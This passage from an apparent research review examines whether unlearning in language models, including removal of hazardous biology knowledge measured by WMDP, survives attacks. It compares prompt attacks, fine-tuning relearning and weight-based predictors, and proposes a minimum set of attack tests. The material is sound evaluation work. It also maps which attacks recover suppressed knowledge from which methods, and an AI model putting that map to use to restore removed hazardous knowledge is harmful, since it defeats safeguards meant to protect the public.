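After accounting for ordinary WMDP-Bio accuracy, most tampering results were also only weakly related to performance on a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute. The exceptions were pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia.

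### Which kind of fine-tuning resembles prompting?

Fan and colleagues found that, across their twelve methods, resistance to optimized prompts tracked resistance to in-domain relearning more closely than resistance to out-of-domain fine-tuning. They attribute this to prompts and in-domain relearning both being worst-case attacks that use material related to the forget set, unlike fine-tuning on maths problems or film reviews.

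Che and colleagues found the opposite. The effect of fine-tuning on Wikipedia correlated with that of prompt attacks, while the effect of fine-tuning on biology papers mainly provided an upper bound. The two studies measured different things, since Che and colleagues compared rises in accuracy across many snapshots, and Fan and colleagues compared post-attack accuracy across one model per method. Damage to the models could also explain part of Fan and colleagues' correlation, because their divergence-driven models resisted both relearning and prompt attacks but wrote poorly. Neither kind of fine-tuning is an established substitute for prompt attacks.

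Testing with one kind of fine-tuning can't replace testing with the other either. Fan and colleagues repeated their comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from a different developer. The table gives WMDP accuracy, where lower is better.

| Fine-tuning data | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.70 | 0.35 |
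| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Forget set | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Training on the forget set raised RMU's accuracy by 47 points, but an evaluator who fine-tuned only on maths would have concluded that RMU was almost perfectly robust.

### Distance from the original model

Predicting resistance from the weights, without running an attack, would be even more convenient. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough that they could train the ideal comparison model from scratch. In their main experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, and then made it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a model can usually label an ordinary aeroplane correctly even if it never trained on that picture.

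Unlearning reduced accuracy on these pictures to around 50%, roughly the same as a model trained without them. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised accuracy to nearly 100% for several methods, including SCRUB and RR. The model trained without the pictures stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the retain set alone does not explain the increase.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared two properties of the unlearned models. The first is weight distance, the straight-line distance $\lVert\theta_u-\theta_0\rVert_2$ between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the unlearned weights $\theta_u$. The second is linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models on the line between them:

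$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_u,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

Two models are linearly connected if mixing their weights in any proportion never causes a sharp rise in loss, called a barrier. More formally, the loss of each mix should be no higher than the average of the two models' losses, weighted in the same proportion.

Methods that resisted relearning generally moved the weights further from the original model than the most vulnerable methods did, and had a barrier between the original and unlearned models. Distance predicted resistance more reliably than the barrier did. A method that Siddiqui and colleagues designed to create a barrier moved the weights relatively little and resisted relearning less well than two methods that moved them a long way. One of those two adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model on retain data, much like UNDO.

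The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy. TAR added no resistance in these experiments, despite its results on language models, so findings from image classifiers may not carry over to language models either.

### Does distance work in language models?

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports one result that fits the theory. Its method for reducing toxic output, REPO, changed the weights more than DPO and NPO did, and it resisted relearning better than either. But this comparison involves only three methods, which also differ in other ways.

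A more direct test by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues is less encouraging. They compared weight distance with their own measure, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG), which depends on where the changes fall:

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal F,D)-\cos(\mathcal R,D).$$

$D$ contains the squared change to each weight. $\mathcal F$ is larger for large weights whose inputs are more active on forget text than on retain text, and $\mathcal R$ is larger for large weights where the reverse is true. A high FRAG means unlearning mostly changed weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

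The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, averaged over three sizes of forget set. Recovery is the rise in extraction strength after fine-tuning on forget and retain data together. Selective pruning removes groups of weights that matter more for the forget set, while FRP, the researchers' own method, prunes individual weights.

| Method | Weight distance | FRAG | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
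| RMU | 0.769 | 0.004 | 0.637 |
| GradDiff | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.318 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.315 |
| NPO | 0.748 | 0.000 | 0.205 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.113 |
| FRP | 111.5 | 3.159 | 0.049 |

NPO and RMU moved almost the same distance, but RMU recovered three times as much. Across 30 individual models of both sizes, the Spearman correlation with recovery was −0.36 for distance and −0.78 for FRAG, where a more negative value means a better predictor. Without FRP, which the researchers designed on the same principle as FRAG, the correlation weakened to −0.10 for distance but only to −0.74 for FRAG.

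FRAG is less useful for choosing among ordinary methods than these correlations suggest. Among the first four rows of the table, a higher FRAG goes with more recovery, when it should predict less. The strong overall correlation probably comes from the difference between pruning and the other methods, or from differences between forget-set sizes. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates selective edits from dense ones much better than it ranks dense methods. The pruned FRP model also had lower utility before the attack, at 0.384 compared with 0.596 for a model trained without the forgotten authors.

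Evidence from mode connectivity is less direct. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, mixed the weights of original and unlearned language models in varying proportions. As the mix moved from the original weights to the unlearned ones, the model often behaved much like the original for most of the way, then forgot a lot over a short stretch. If an unlearned model lies just beyond such a stretch, a small change to its weights might bring the knowledge back.

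Cheng and Amiri found that averaging the weights of several models along a path between two NPO models made unlearning more robust to fine-tuning on Wikipedia. On a similar path between two RMU models, scores for forgetting and retained knowledge barely changed, but a measure of privacy leakage ranged from about −100 to +100, so models with similar weights and similar forgetting can differ greatly in how much they leak. Cheng and Amiri did not test whether barriers between original and unlearned models predict which methods resist relearning.

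### A minimum set of tests

Based on these results, an evaluator can skip some attacks but can't rely on a single one. A reasonable minimum set of attacks depends on what the attacker can access.

| Attacker's access | Minimum tests |
|---|---|
| Prompts only | One optimized string that must work across many questions; prompts with worked examples; short LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks as a rough upper bound |
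| Fine-tuning service | The prompt tests; fine-tuning on some forget facts and testing on others; fine-tuning on harmless text from the same field; fine-tuning on an unrelated task |
| Full weights | All the tests above, with longer fine-tuning and several learning rates and random seeds; 4-bit quantization; removing a direction from the activations |

For a model that users can only prompt, an evaluator can test one optimized string instead of several because their results are strongly correlated. Worked examples need a separate test because NPO did so badly against them. The developer, who has the weights, can also run the fine-tuning attacks, and it is reassuring if those attacks recover little. A model from which they recover a lot may still resist prompts, as RR did in Che and colleagues' tests, so the evaluator should search through many rewritten questions before deciding.

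Whether NPO or RMU resists fine-tuning better depends on the text used, and a fine-tuning service may let customers upload only some kinds of text, so the test should include all three kinds of data. If attackers have the full weights, quantization and direction removal need their own tests, because nobody has shown that fine-tuning results predict resistance to them. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model is safe to release can start with fine-tuning and stop as soon as an attack recovers most of the knowledge. To rank methods, an evaluator has to run the same full set of attacks on each one.
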